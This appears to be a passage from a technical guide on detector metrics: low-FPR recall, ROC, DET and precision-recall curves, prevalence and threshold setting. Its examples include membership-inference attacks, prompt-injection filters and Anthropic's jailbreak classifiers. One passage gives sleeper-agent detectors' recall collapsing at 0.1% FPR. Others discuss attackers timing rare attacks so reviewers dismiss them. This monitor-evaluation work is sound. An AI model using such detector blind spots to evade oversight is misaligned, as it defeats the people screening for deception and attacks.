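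### Carlini and colleagues on membership inference

The most influential case for reporting recall at a low FPR came from membership inference. Researchers in that field had mostly reported AUC or balanced accuracy, which is accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues objected that both metrics are averages, and compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. The two attacks have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first would be a serious breach of privacy.

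They found a real example in the simple loss score, using an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, with another 25,000 as non-members. The score had a balanced accuracy of 60%, which suggests that the classifier leaks membership. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, every picture was a non-member. The score could reliably identify some non-members but not members, and its recall was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

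The reason is that a model has a low loss on an easy picture, such as a typical horse, whether or not it trained on that picture. LiRA, an attack built by Carlini and colleagues, therefore estimates a separate likelihood ratio for each picture. It trains many "shadow" models, half of them on data that includes the picture, and records each model's confidence on it. It then fits one normal curve to the confidences of the models trained on the picture and another to the rest, and compares how likely the target model's confidence is under each curve.

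They also re-scored seven earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 in the same way:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Modified entropy, adjusted for each class | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Change in loss when noise is added | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss minus shadow models' average loss | 59.1% | 1.3% |
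| Loss with a separate threshold for each picture | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Tests on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |

Random flagging would have a recall of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Four of the seven earlier attacks have a recall near or below that. Of the seven, the attack with the lowest balanced accuracy has the highest recall. It makes confident guesses only about the 10% of pictures least like the others, so its balanced accuracy can never be high.

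The same people developed LiRA and chose the measure by which it wins, which is a reason for caution. But LiRA also had the highest balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, and was within 0.1 points of the best on a text dataset, so its lead doesn't depend on the new measure. The measure also affected which model looked easier to attack. By AUC it was the ImageNet model, but at low FPRs it was the CIFAR-10 model.

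### Logarithmic axes

On an ordinary ROC graph, FPRs below 1% occupy only the leftmost hundredth of the width. Carlini and colleagues recommend logarithmic scales on both axes, which give equal space to each factor of ten. If the FPR axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, the range up to 1% takes up three-fifths of the width. Random flagging still appears as a straight diagonal, so readers can see where a method does no better than chance.

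Logarithmic scales cannot show zero, so an attack that catches nothing at a low FPR disappears from that part of the graph. They also compress high recalls, so 90% and 99% look almost the same, which matters little in membership inference but a great deal for a good spam filter. The left end of the graph also needs a lot of data. An FPR of 0.001% is one false positive per 100,000 non-members, and the CIFAR-10 test had only 25,000, although Carlini and colleagues repeated their attacks ten times.

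A **detection error trade-off** (DET) plot deals with the compression of high recalls. Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997), in *The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance*, introduced it for recognising speakers and languages. It shows the miss rate instead of recall, so recalls of 90% and 99% become miss rates of 10% and 1%. Both axes use the scale Φ⁻¹, which stretches out rates close to 0% and 100%. If the scores are normal with equal variance, the formula for recall becomes

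Φ⁻¹(miss rate) = −d − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

which is a straight line. The bell-curve detector would therefore appear as a sloping line, and the split detector as a nearly level one at a miss rate of 20%. Better detectors lie closer to the bottom left.

### How far the practice has spread

By 2026, recall at a low FPR was a standard measure in membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes leading recent work as focusing on FPRs of 1% or less. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) makes recall at a low FPR the primary measure for privacy audits. Neither reports how many papers use this measure, and some recent work omits it. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists accuracy, precision, recall, FPR and AUC as its measures,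 but not recall at a fixed FPR.

Papers that report recall at a fixed FPR do not all use the same FPR. Carlini and colleagues suggested 0.1% or 0.001%. *BudgetLeak* (2025) follows them in using 0.1%, while *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses 1%, alongside AUC and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. The different FPRs alone make recalls from these papers incomparable, and their data also differ.

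The two invented detectors have a real counterpart in *ImpMIA* (2025), which compares its own attack with an older one, GradNorm, on CIFAR-10. Both have an AUC of about 0.81, but the new attack has much higher recall at very low FPRs, reaching 2.76% in one comparison. AUC and recall at a low FPR can also rise together. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) generates an artificial image that produces similar activity inside the model to the picture under test, then runs an existing attack on the artificial image. This raised AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, and recall at an FPR of 1% was more than ten times that of strong earlier attacks.

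The idea has also reached AI alignment, where researchers build detectors for models that deceive their users or pursue goals of their own. Anthropic published detectors for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, and reported AUCs of 97% to 99%. In response, a researcher with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, publicly asked anyone presenting a misalignment detector to report recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. The researcher argued that rare events matter in both privacy and alignment, and that AUCs so close to 100% leave little room to compare detectors.

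According to figures given in a reply, the detector in Anthropic's main result had a recall of 96.8% at an FPR of 5% and 89.5% at 1%, but only 25.6% at 0.1%. An operator screening millions of harmless conversations would probably need an FPR of 0.1%, at which the detector misses about three-quarters of the cases it was built to find.

### Partial AUC

The area under the left end of the curve is a compromise between the full area and a single point. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed measuring part of the area when only some FPRs are of interest. The **partial AUC** up to an FPR of f is the area under the curve between 0 and f. Dividing it by f gives the average recall over that range. Up to an FPR of 1%, average recall is about 21% for the bell-curve detector and 80% for the split detector.

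The raw area is awkward to read because its maximum is f, so a perfect detector scores only 0.01 when f is 1%. Random flagging scores f²/2. McClish's standardised form rescales the area so that random flagging gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, as with the ordinary AUC:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

Up to an FPR of 1%, the bell-curve detector has a standardised partial AUC of 0.60 and the split detector 0.90. A paper needs to state whether its partial AUC is raw or standardised. In the Python library scikit-learn, setting a maximum FPR in the AUC function returns the standardised value. A reader who took the bell-curve detector's 0.60 for its average recall would overestimate that recall almost threefold.

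Partial AUC still depends on the choice of f. It also gives equal weight to equal widths of FPR, so FPRs above 0.1% get nine-tenths of the weight in a partial AUC up to 1%. A smaller f or the curve itself is more useful to someone who needs an FPR of 0.1%.

### Can authors pick a flattering FPR?

Recall at one low FPR is also a single point on the ROC curve, and an author who has seen the results can pick whichever low FPR makes a detector look best. Suppose a test has 2,000 benign inputs, three of which are security newsletters that quote real attacks and score higher than nearly all of the attacks in the test. An FPR of 0.1% allows two false positives, so the threshold must be above at least one newsletter, and recall might be 5%. An FPR of 0.2% allows four, so the threshold can fall below all three newsletters, and recall might rise to 70%.

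Choosing the FPR before the test prevents this, ideally based on how many false alarms the operator can handle. Reporting recall at several FPRs a factor of ten apart makes it harder, and publishing the whole curve on a logarithmic scale would expose the jump between 0.1% and 0.2%. Carlini and colleagues treat recall at a fixed FPR as an optional summary and say papers should always include the full curve.

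The low-FPR end of the curve can also be the wrong one to examine. The loss score has a recall of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, but it recognises some non-members very well, which is useful to an auditor who wants to establish that a record was *not* in the training data. For such cases, *A Full-Pipeline Framework* also measures the share of non-members correctly cleared when the miss rate is held low.

AUC has an advantage here because the author does not choose an FPR. It also usually varies less from one sample to the next, because it uses every score in the test, whereas recall at an FPR of 0.1% depends on a threshold set by a handful of benign inputs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends AUC where the number of inputs to flag is fixed but the threshold is uncertain. This is roughly the position of a security team that reviews the fifty highest-scoring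 messages each day, whatever their scores.

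## Precision, the rarity of attacks and the precision-recall curve

A detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that are real attacks. A security team reviewing those messages will want to know the precision, but can't calculate it from the ROC curve alone, because the curve doesn't show prevalence, the share of all messages that are attacks.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

Let p be the prevalence. Out of all inputs, a share p × recall are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − p) × FPR are benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

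precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR]

This is Bayes' rule applied to detection. It turns the probability of a flag given an attack, which is recall, into the probability of an attack given a flag. Here is the invented detector, with its recall of 90% and FPR of 1%, at five prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 0.01 |
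| 1 in 11 (the original test set) | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

On a balanced benchmark, nearly every flag is correct, but when only one input in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer would go through 111 false alarms for each real attack flagged.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × recall / FPR

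The invented detector's recall is 90 times its FPR, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 at any prevalence. Because the ratio of recall to FPR doesn't depend on prevalence, it is easy to convert a published precision from one prevalence to another. For example, this conversion reproduces the fall in precision from 0.893 to 0.070 in *PIDS-Bench*. A precision of 0.893 is odds of about 8.3 to 1. Going from one injection in ten inputs to one in a thousand divides those odds by 111, to 0.075, which is a precision of 0.070.

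An operator can also solve for the FPR that a target precision requires:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and recall is 90%, a precision of 90% requires an FPR of about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 benign inputs. The invented detector's FPR of 1% is a thousand times higher. Improving recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught every attack would still need an FPR of 0.0011%. If the FPR stayed at 1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

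Nearly all inputs that the detector doesn't flag are benign, but this is mostly because attacks are rare. When one input in 10,000 is an attack, an input is 99.99% likely to be benign before the detector runs, and 99.999% likely if the detector doesn't flag it.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that because attacks are rare, the FPR, not recall, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

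He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. About 20 of the million records therefore come from an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, it is 58%. If the detector classifies records in groups of ten, it handles 100,000 events and raises about one false alarm a day. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 a day, and precision would be around 2% even with perfect recall. The officer might have time to check 100 alarms, but Axelsson expected anyone who found 98 of them false to stop checking.

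This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. He relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

He then compared his requirement, a recall of 70% at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, with published test results. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour had FPRs at least ten times too high. Some that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, though he doubted that the tests showed how they would perform in real use. Several systems had FPRs between ten and a thousand times his limit, so between about one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real.

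The requirement also depends on what counts as one input. Axelsson assumed that an intrusion affects a single event, but conceded that an intruder using a stolen account could affect many more. If each of the two intrusions touched 100 events, the prevalence would be 200 in 100,000, and an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the same 58% precision. Axelsson also assumed the 2-in-100,000 figure, and called for measurements to replace it.

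### Attackers can change the prevalence

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit data while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. But the prevalence on any given day depends on how many attacks the attackers choose to send.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 benign inputs a day and uses the invented detector. One day, it also receives ten attacks. The detector catches nine of them and raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.9%. The next day, someone automates the attack and sends 10,000. The detector catches 9,000 and again raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. A manager tracking precision would see a large improvement, although the detector has not changed.

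The calculation assumes that the new attacks are as varied as those in the test, but attacks in a real campaign would probably be less varied. If a campaign sent 10,000 copies of one message, they would all get the same score, so the detector would catch either all of them or none. Recall would then change as well as prevalence.

An attacker may also prefer to attack rarely. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms and likely to be lax. On the quiet day, more than 99% of the alarms are false, so a tired reviewer might dismiss a single careful attack even if the detector flagged it.

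Precision in live use is therefore a good guide to the reviewers' workload but not to whether the detector has changed. The number of false alarms divided by the number of inputs is better for detecting such a change. While attacks are rare, this ratio is very close to the FPR, and a sudden increase in attacks doesn't raise it.

### Building the precision-recall curve

A **precision-recall curve** plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. The five attacks and five benign inputs from the hand-drawn ROC curve give these points:

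| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

The curve has a sawtooth shape because flagging another benign input lowers precision without changing recall, while flagging another attack raises recall and usually precision. A perfect detector's curve runs along the top of the graph to the upper right corner. If the threshold is above the highest score, the detector flags nothing, so precision is 0 divided by 0 and the curve has no point there.

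At the lowest threshold, the detector flags everything and its precision equals the prevalence, here 50%. Random flagging has this precision at every recall, so its curve is a horizontal line at the prevalence. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give the example of one positive for every ten negatives, where this baseline is 0.09.

The baseline can be very high when attacks are common. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scores random predictions at a range of class mixes and warns that an area of 0.90 under the precision-recall curve can result from guessing. In the prompt-injection test set used by Lan and colleagues, 88.2% of the inputs were attacks, so random flagging would have an area of about 0.88.

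### The link to the ROC curve

On a given test set, the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve contain the same information. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that each point on one corresponds to exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. Because the numbers of attacks and benign inputs are fixed, the two values at a point on either curve are enough to calculate the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

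They also proved that if one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the ROC graph, the same is true on the precision-recall graph, and vice versa. Two detectors with equal recall catch the same number of attacks, and the one with the lower FPR flags fewer benign inputs, so it has the higher precision.

When two detectors' curves cross, the detector with the larger area under the ROC curve can have the smaller area under the precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while another has areas of 0.875 and 0.038. The first ranking has the larger precision-recall area because it puts more than half of the positives near the very top of the list, where precision is high.

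Joining the points takes more care than on a ROC graph. Suppose a detector on the same 20 attacks and 2,000 benign inputs has one threshold that flags 5 attacks and 5 benign inputs, and a lower one that flags 10 attacks and 30 benign inputs. No score falls in between. An operator who wanted an intermediate recall would have to flag some of the tied inputs at random, which would add five benign inputs for each extra attack. Davis and Goadrich calculate the resulting precision, shown here beside the values on a straight line:

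| Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Recall | Precision | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 30% | 37.5% | 45% |
| 7 | 15 | 35% | 31.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 20 | 40% | 28.6% | 35% |
| 9 | 25 | 45% | 26.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 50% | 25.0% | 25% |

A straight line between two points on the precision-recall curve is too high everywhere between them, and the error can be very large when the points are far apart. In one extreme published example, the test set has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the curve is drawn from a single point with a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. The area under the curve is 0.50 with straight lines and 0.031 with the correct curve. A language model that scores inputs from 1 to 10 has at most ten thresholds, so its points may well be far apart.

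### Average precision

**Average precision** (AP) summarises the precision-recall curve without joining the points at all. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the rise in recall since the previous threshold, and adds up the results:

AP = Σ (recall at this threshold − recall at the previous one) × precision at this threshold

Only thresholds that catch another attack contribute to average precision (AP). In the example with ten inputs, each of the five attacks adds 20 percentage points of recall, so AP = 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667 + 0.625) ≈ 0.81. This is the average of the precisions found by setting the threshold at each attack's score in turn. Random flagging would get an AP of about 0.5 on the same inputs.

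*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes average precision (AP) as a simple approximation to the area under the precision-recall curve. Authors often use the two names interchangeably, so a paper should state which calculation it used, along with the prevalence. AP also has sampling error, so papers should give a confidence interval for it.

### Re-weighting a curve to a stated prevalence

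Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic, because a test with one attack in 10,000 would need ten million inputs to include 1,000 attacks. The precision-recall curve from such a test is correct for the test set but too high for the traffic. Redrawing it requires only the recall and FPR at each threshold, which go into the Bayes formula together with the new prevalence. For the invented detector's three thresholds, the result is:

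| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision at 1 in 11 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 5% | 66% | 1.9% |
| As tested | 90% | 1% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 41% |

The three points keep their horizontal positions but move down by very different amounts. In the original test, raising the threshold from the middle setting to the highest improved precision by less than 9 percentage points. At one attack in 1,000, the same change multiplies precision by five.

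The other way to do this is to give each benign input a weight. If the attacks keep a weight of 1, the weight of a benign input is

weight = (1 − p) / p × attacks in the test / benign inputs in the test

For the invented test set and a prevalence of one in 1,000, the weight is 999 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 99.9. The 100 false positives then count as 9,990, and precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3% as before. Most software for calculating average precision accepts weights, so the same method can be used to calculate it at the new prevalence.

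AP cannot be converted from one prevalence to another without the scores or the whole curve. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried subtracting the random baseline from the area under the precision-recall curve, dividing the area by the baseline, and rescaling the area between the baseline and 1. None removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of the detector's curve.

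Re-weighting does not add information about rare false positives. Suppose that at a very high threshold the detector catches 60% of the attacks and flags none of the 10,000 benign inputs. Re-weighting leaves the false positives at zero, so the re-weighted precision is 100% even at one attack in 10,000 inputs. But a detector with a true FPR of about 0.03% could also flag none of the 10,000 benign inputs, and its precision at that attack rate would be only 17%. A re-weighted precision therefore needs a confidence interval even more than the original precision does.

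The operator also has to estimate the prevalence. One option is to inspect the flagged inputs for a period, count the real attacks, and divide by the recall from the test to estimate the total number of attacks, then divide that by the total number of inputs. For example, if the operator finds nine attacks among the flagged inputs, out of 100,010 inputs in total, and the recall is 90%, the estimated prevalence is about one in 10,000. This estimate will be too low if the live attacks are harder to catch than those in the test, so it is sensible to calculate precision for several prevalences.

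### Which curve suits rare attacks?

Many papers advise using the precision-recall curve, or the area under it, when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view of performance on such data, because a large increase in false positives may barely change the FPR.

Saito and Rehmsmeier supported this with simulations. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives from fixed distributions, so each classifier's ROC curve was the same in both cases. At a recall of 50%, one classifier had about 160 false positives in the balanced test and 1,600 in the imbalanced test, and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%. Two classifiers had the same ROC AUC of 0.8, though one put many more positives at the top of its ranking. Their precision-recall curves differed in both tests.

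They then tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, on a dataset with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but the highest precision-recall area, 0.106. A biologist who saw only RNAmicro's AUC could easily expect most of its predictions to be right.

Richardson and colleagues reply that nothing is wrong with the ROC curve in such cases. In their simulations, the AUC of a given classifier stayed the same as positives fell from half of the data to 1%, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. The same point on a ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 at one class mix and 0.39 at another. They conclude that precision describes a classifier on a particular dataset, and anyone with the ROC curve and the prevalence can calculate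 it. They show that a partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% also separates the two classifiers with equal AUCs, without depending on prevalence.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* similarly argues that the precision-recall area tends to be lower than the ROC area (AUC) when positives are rare because the two measure different things, and that the gap doesn't mean AUC overestimates performance. RNAmicro's precision-recall area of 0.054 is far below its AUC of 0.886, but well above the 0.008 that random flagging would have scored.

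McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Set the threshold at the score of each attack in turn. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all inputs flagged)

The second formula is average precision, rewritten to resemble the first. It divides by the share of inputs flagged, so a false positive counts more when the detector has flagged few other inputs, as at the top of the ranking.

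In the ten-input example, one benign input, at 0.80, scores just above an attack at 0.70, and another, at 0.40, scores just above an attack at 0.30. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. Swapping the higher pair raises AP from 0.81 to 0.86, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.83. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, AUC rewards such swaps equally and AP rewards those at higher scores more, whether positives are rare or common. They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area.

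They recommend AUC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how the models will be used, and when missed positives do serious harm. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are the main concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials. A security team that can investigate only a handful of alarms is in much the same position as the drug developers. A filter that is the last barrier before an AI agent acts on a message is closer to the case where misses do serious harm, though it can't tolerate many false alarms either.

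They also found that selecting models by the precision-recall area is risky when the data contain groups with different prevalences. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, repeatedly choosing the best of several random changes by this area improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second. Choosing by AUC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and closer to the prediction where the prevalences differed more. If attacks are common in emails but rare in calendar entries, choosing a detector by AP on the combined data might similarly favour detectors that work well on emails.

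Many papers nevertheless make the general claim. McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. Often the cited papers recommend the precision-recall *curve* for rare positives, not the area under it.

Later papers have not agreed on which area to use. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting missing or future connections in networks, found that the ROC and precision-recall areas differed more on which method was best when positives were rare, and recommended the precision-recall area. This difference shows that the choice of area matters, but not which area is right. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats that AUC can be misleading for rare positives, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary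 classification* (2026) rejects both areas because it aims to keep false detections to a small share of all detections. It instead measures the highest recall possible with that share under a cap.

For detectors of rare attacks, much of the dispute disappears once authors state a prevalence. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't justify the precision-recall area, but Saito and Rehmsmeier are also right that readers find precision easier to interpret than an FPR. The least useful figure is AP at whatever mix of attacks and benign inputs the tester happened to collect. AP at a realistic prevalence is much better. The two invented detectors with an AUC of 0.90 have similar APs on a balanced set, but not when attacks are rare:

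| Detector | AUC | AP at 1 in 2 | AP at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Split | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

### The low-prior objection in membership inference

Membership inference researchers adopted recall at a low FPR so they could trust an attack's positive guesses. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that a low FPR is not enough. A training set is usually a small part of the population it comes from, so the prior probability that a given record is a member is low, and even a small FPR can produce many false positives.

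The review calculates precision with the Bayes formula, using a 10% prior probability of membership, which it considers generous to the attacker. It calls an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. Below that, it argues, a person whose record the attack flags could plausibly deny being in the data. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset met this standard, though some of the others lacked the figures needed to tell. One attack on CIFAR-100 had a recall of 7.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision was 98.65% with equal numbers of members and non-members, but 89.02% at the 10% prior.

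Defenders of the metric can answer that recall and the FPR are the quantities the review needed for its calculation. In odds form, a precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10% requires recall to be at least 19 × 9 = 171 times the FPR. Recall must therefore be at least 17.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, but only 0.171% at an FPR of 0.001%. Readers can check this on a ROC curve with logarithmic axes and repeat the calculation for another prior.

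The review's figures support this answer. LiRA, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, fails on a dataset of shopping records at an FPR of 0.1%, where its recall of 4.1% gives a precision of 82%. At an FPR of 0.001%, it passes on all three image datasets in the review. On CIFAR-10, its recall of 2.2% is 2,200 times the FPR, which gives a precision of 99.6% at the 10% prior. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 0.1% as low enough for every purpose, but it doesn't undermine fixing a low FPR.

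How low the false-positive rate (FPR) must be depends on the prior probability that a candidate is a member of the training set, which varies with what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows that a patient attended the hospital whose records trained a model might start from 50%. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member, LiRA's precision on CIFAR-10 falls to 69%, even at an FPR of 0.001%. That FPR corresponds to only two or three false positives over all ten repetitions of the CIFAR-10 test, so one or two more could change the estimated precision considerably.

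## Choosing a false-positive rate and setting the threshold

Many papers quote recall at an FPR of 1%, but 1% is only a convention. An operator can work out a suitable FPR from the number of inputs, the number of alarms the staff can check, and the harm each kind of error does. Setting a threshold for that FPR requires benign data, and a low FPR requires a lot of it.

### Deriving the rate from costs

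Where people check every alarm, their time limits the FPR:

FPR ≤ (alarms the staff can check per day − attacks flagged per day) / benign inputs per day

Suppose three reviewers can each check 40 alarms a day, and the detector receives 100,000 benign inputs a day and correctly flags about 20 attacks. The reviewers then have time for about 100 false alarms a day, which is an FPR of 0.1%. Even with steady traffic, the daily number of false alarms would vary between about 80 and 120 by chance, so a cautious operator would choose a lower FPR.

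Where the detector blocks inputs automatically, the harm done by its errors matters more than reviewers' time. The average harm per input is

harm = prevalence × (1 − recall) × harm per miss + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × harm per false alarm

The table shows the hypothetical detector's results on 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are attacks. The last three columns give the total harm, counting one false alarm as 1 and one missed attack as 20, 100 or 1,000.

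| Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Harm if a miss = 20 | Harm if a miss = 100 | Harm if a miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 4,995 | 5,055 | 5,295 | 7,995 |
| As tested | 10 | 999 | 1,199 | 1,999 | 10,999 |
| Higher | 30 | 100 | 700 | 3,100 | 30,100 |

The operator doesn't need to know the ratio of harms precisely. Of these three thresholds, the middle one is best whenever a miss does between about 45 and 570 times as much harm as a false alarm. On a smooth ROC curve, the best operating point is where

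slope = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × harm per false alarm / harm per miss

This calculation needs a prevalence, which attackers can change, and an exchange rate between harms such as blocked emails and stolen passwords, which people will disagree about. Many designers instead cap the FPR and maximise recall under that cap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The developers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on jailbreaks, subject to three caps. Under one cap, the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the FPR on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

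The harm per false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of these filters, in which a classifier that needs very little compute checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to one that needs more. Refusing 5.5% of traffic would be intolerable, but a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation. Anthropic also has a monitor that flags conversations for later review without blocking anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives its FPR as 1%. Its recall is 78%, measured against the verdicts of a more compute-intensive classifier, which may itself be wrong.

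A high FPR can also be justified when each miss could do serious harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, for requests that its filters flagged. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* acknowledges that the filters prioritise robustness and sometimes catch benign technical work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said that under 5% of sessions would trigger it. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that some harmless requests would still be blocked.

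### Screening one task many times

False alarms add up over the tool outputs in an agent's task just as they do over the windows of a long document. If the FPR per output is f and the errors are independent, the detector stops a benign task with k outputs with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

At an FPR of 1% and 20 outputs, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

| Outputs per task | Benign tasks stopped at 1% per output | Benign tasks stopped at 0.1% per output | FPR per output needed to stop only 1% of tasks |
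|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.050% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.010% |

Errors within a task are often not independent. If a detector wrongly flags one calendar entry because of its format, it will probably flag the next one too. With 20 outputs per task and a 1% false-positive rate per output, the share of benign tasks stopped could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same tasks, to 20%, if no task has more than one. In Liu's AgentDojo data, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of clean outputs, and tasks had an average of 3.5 clean outputs each. If errors were independent, it would block about 70% of tasks, but it blocked 59.8%. Clustered false alarms could explain the difference, and so could variation in the number of outputs per task.

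An operator who wants a per-task FPR can avoid the formula by recording the highest score in each benign task and setting the threshold on those maxima. This requires many more outputs, because each task adds only one entry to the calibration set, but the resulting FPR is the share of benign tasks flagged and accounts for any clustering within tasks.

False alarms also add up when several detectors screen the same input. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, built an auditor that looks for attacks in a language model's internal activity. It raises an alarm if either of two tests does, so each test gets half of the permitted FPR. If the total is 1%, each test may flag 0.5% of benign inputs, and together they flag at most 1%, however much their errors overlap.

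### Two published examples

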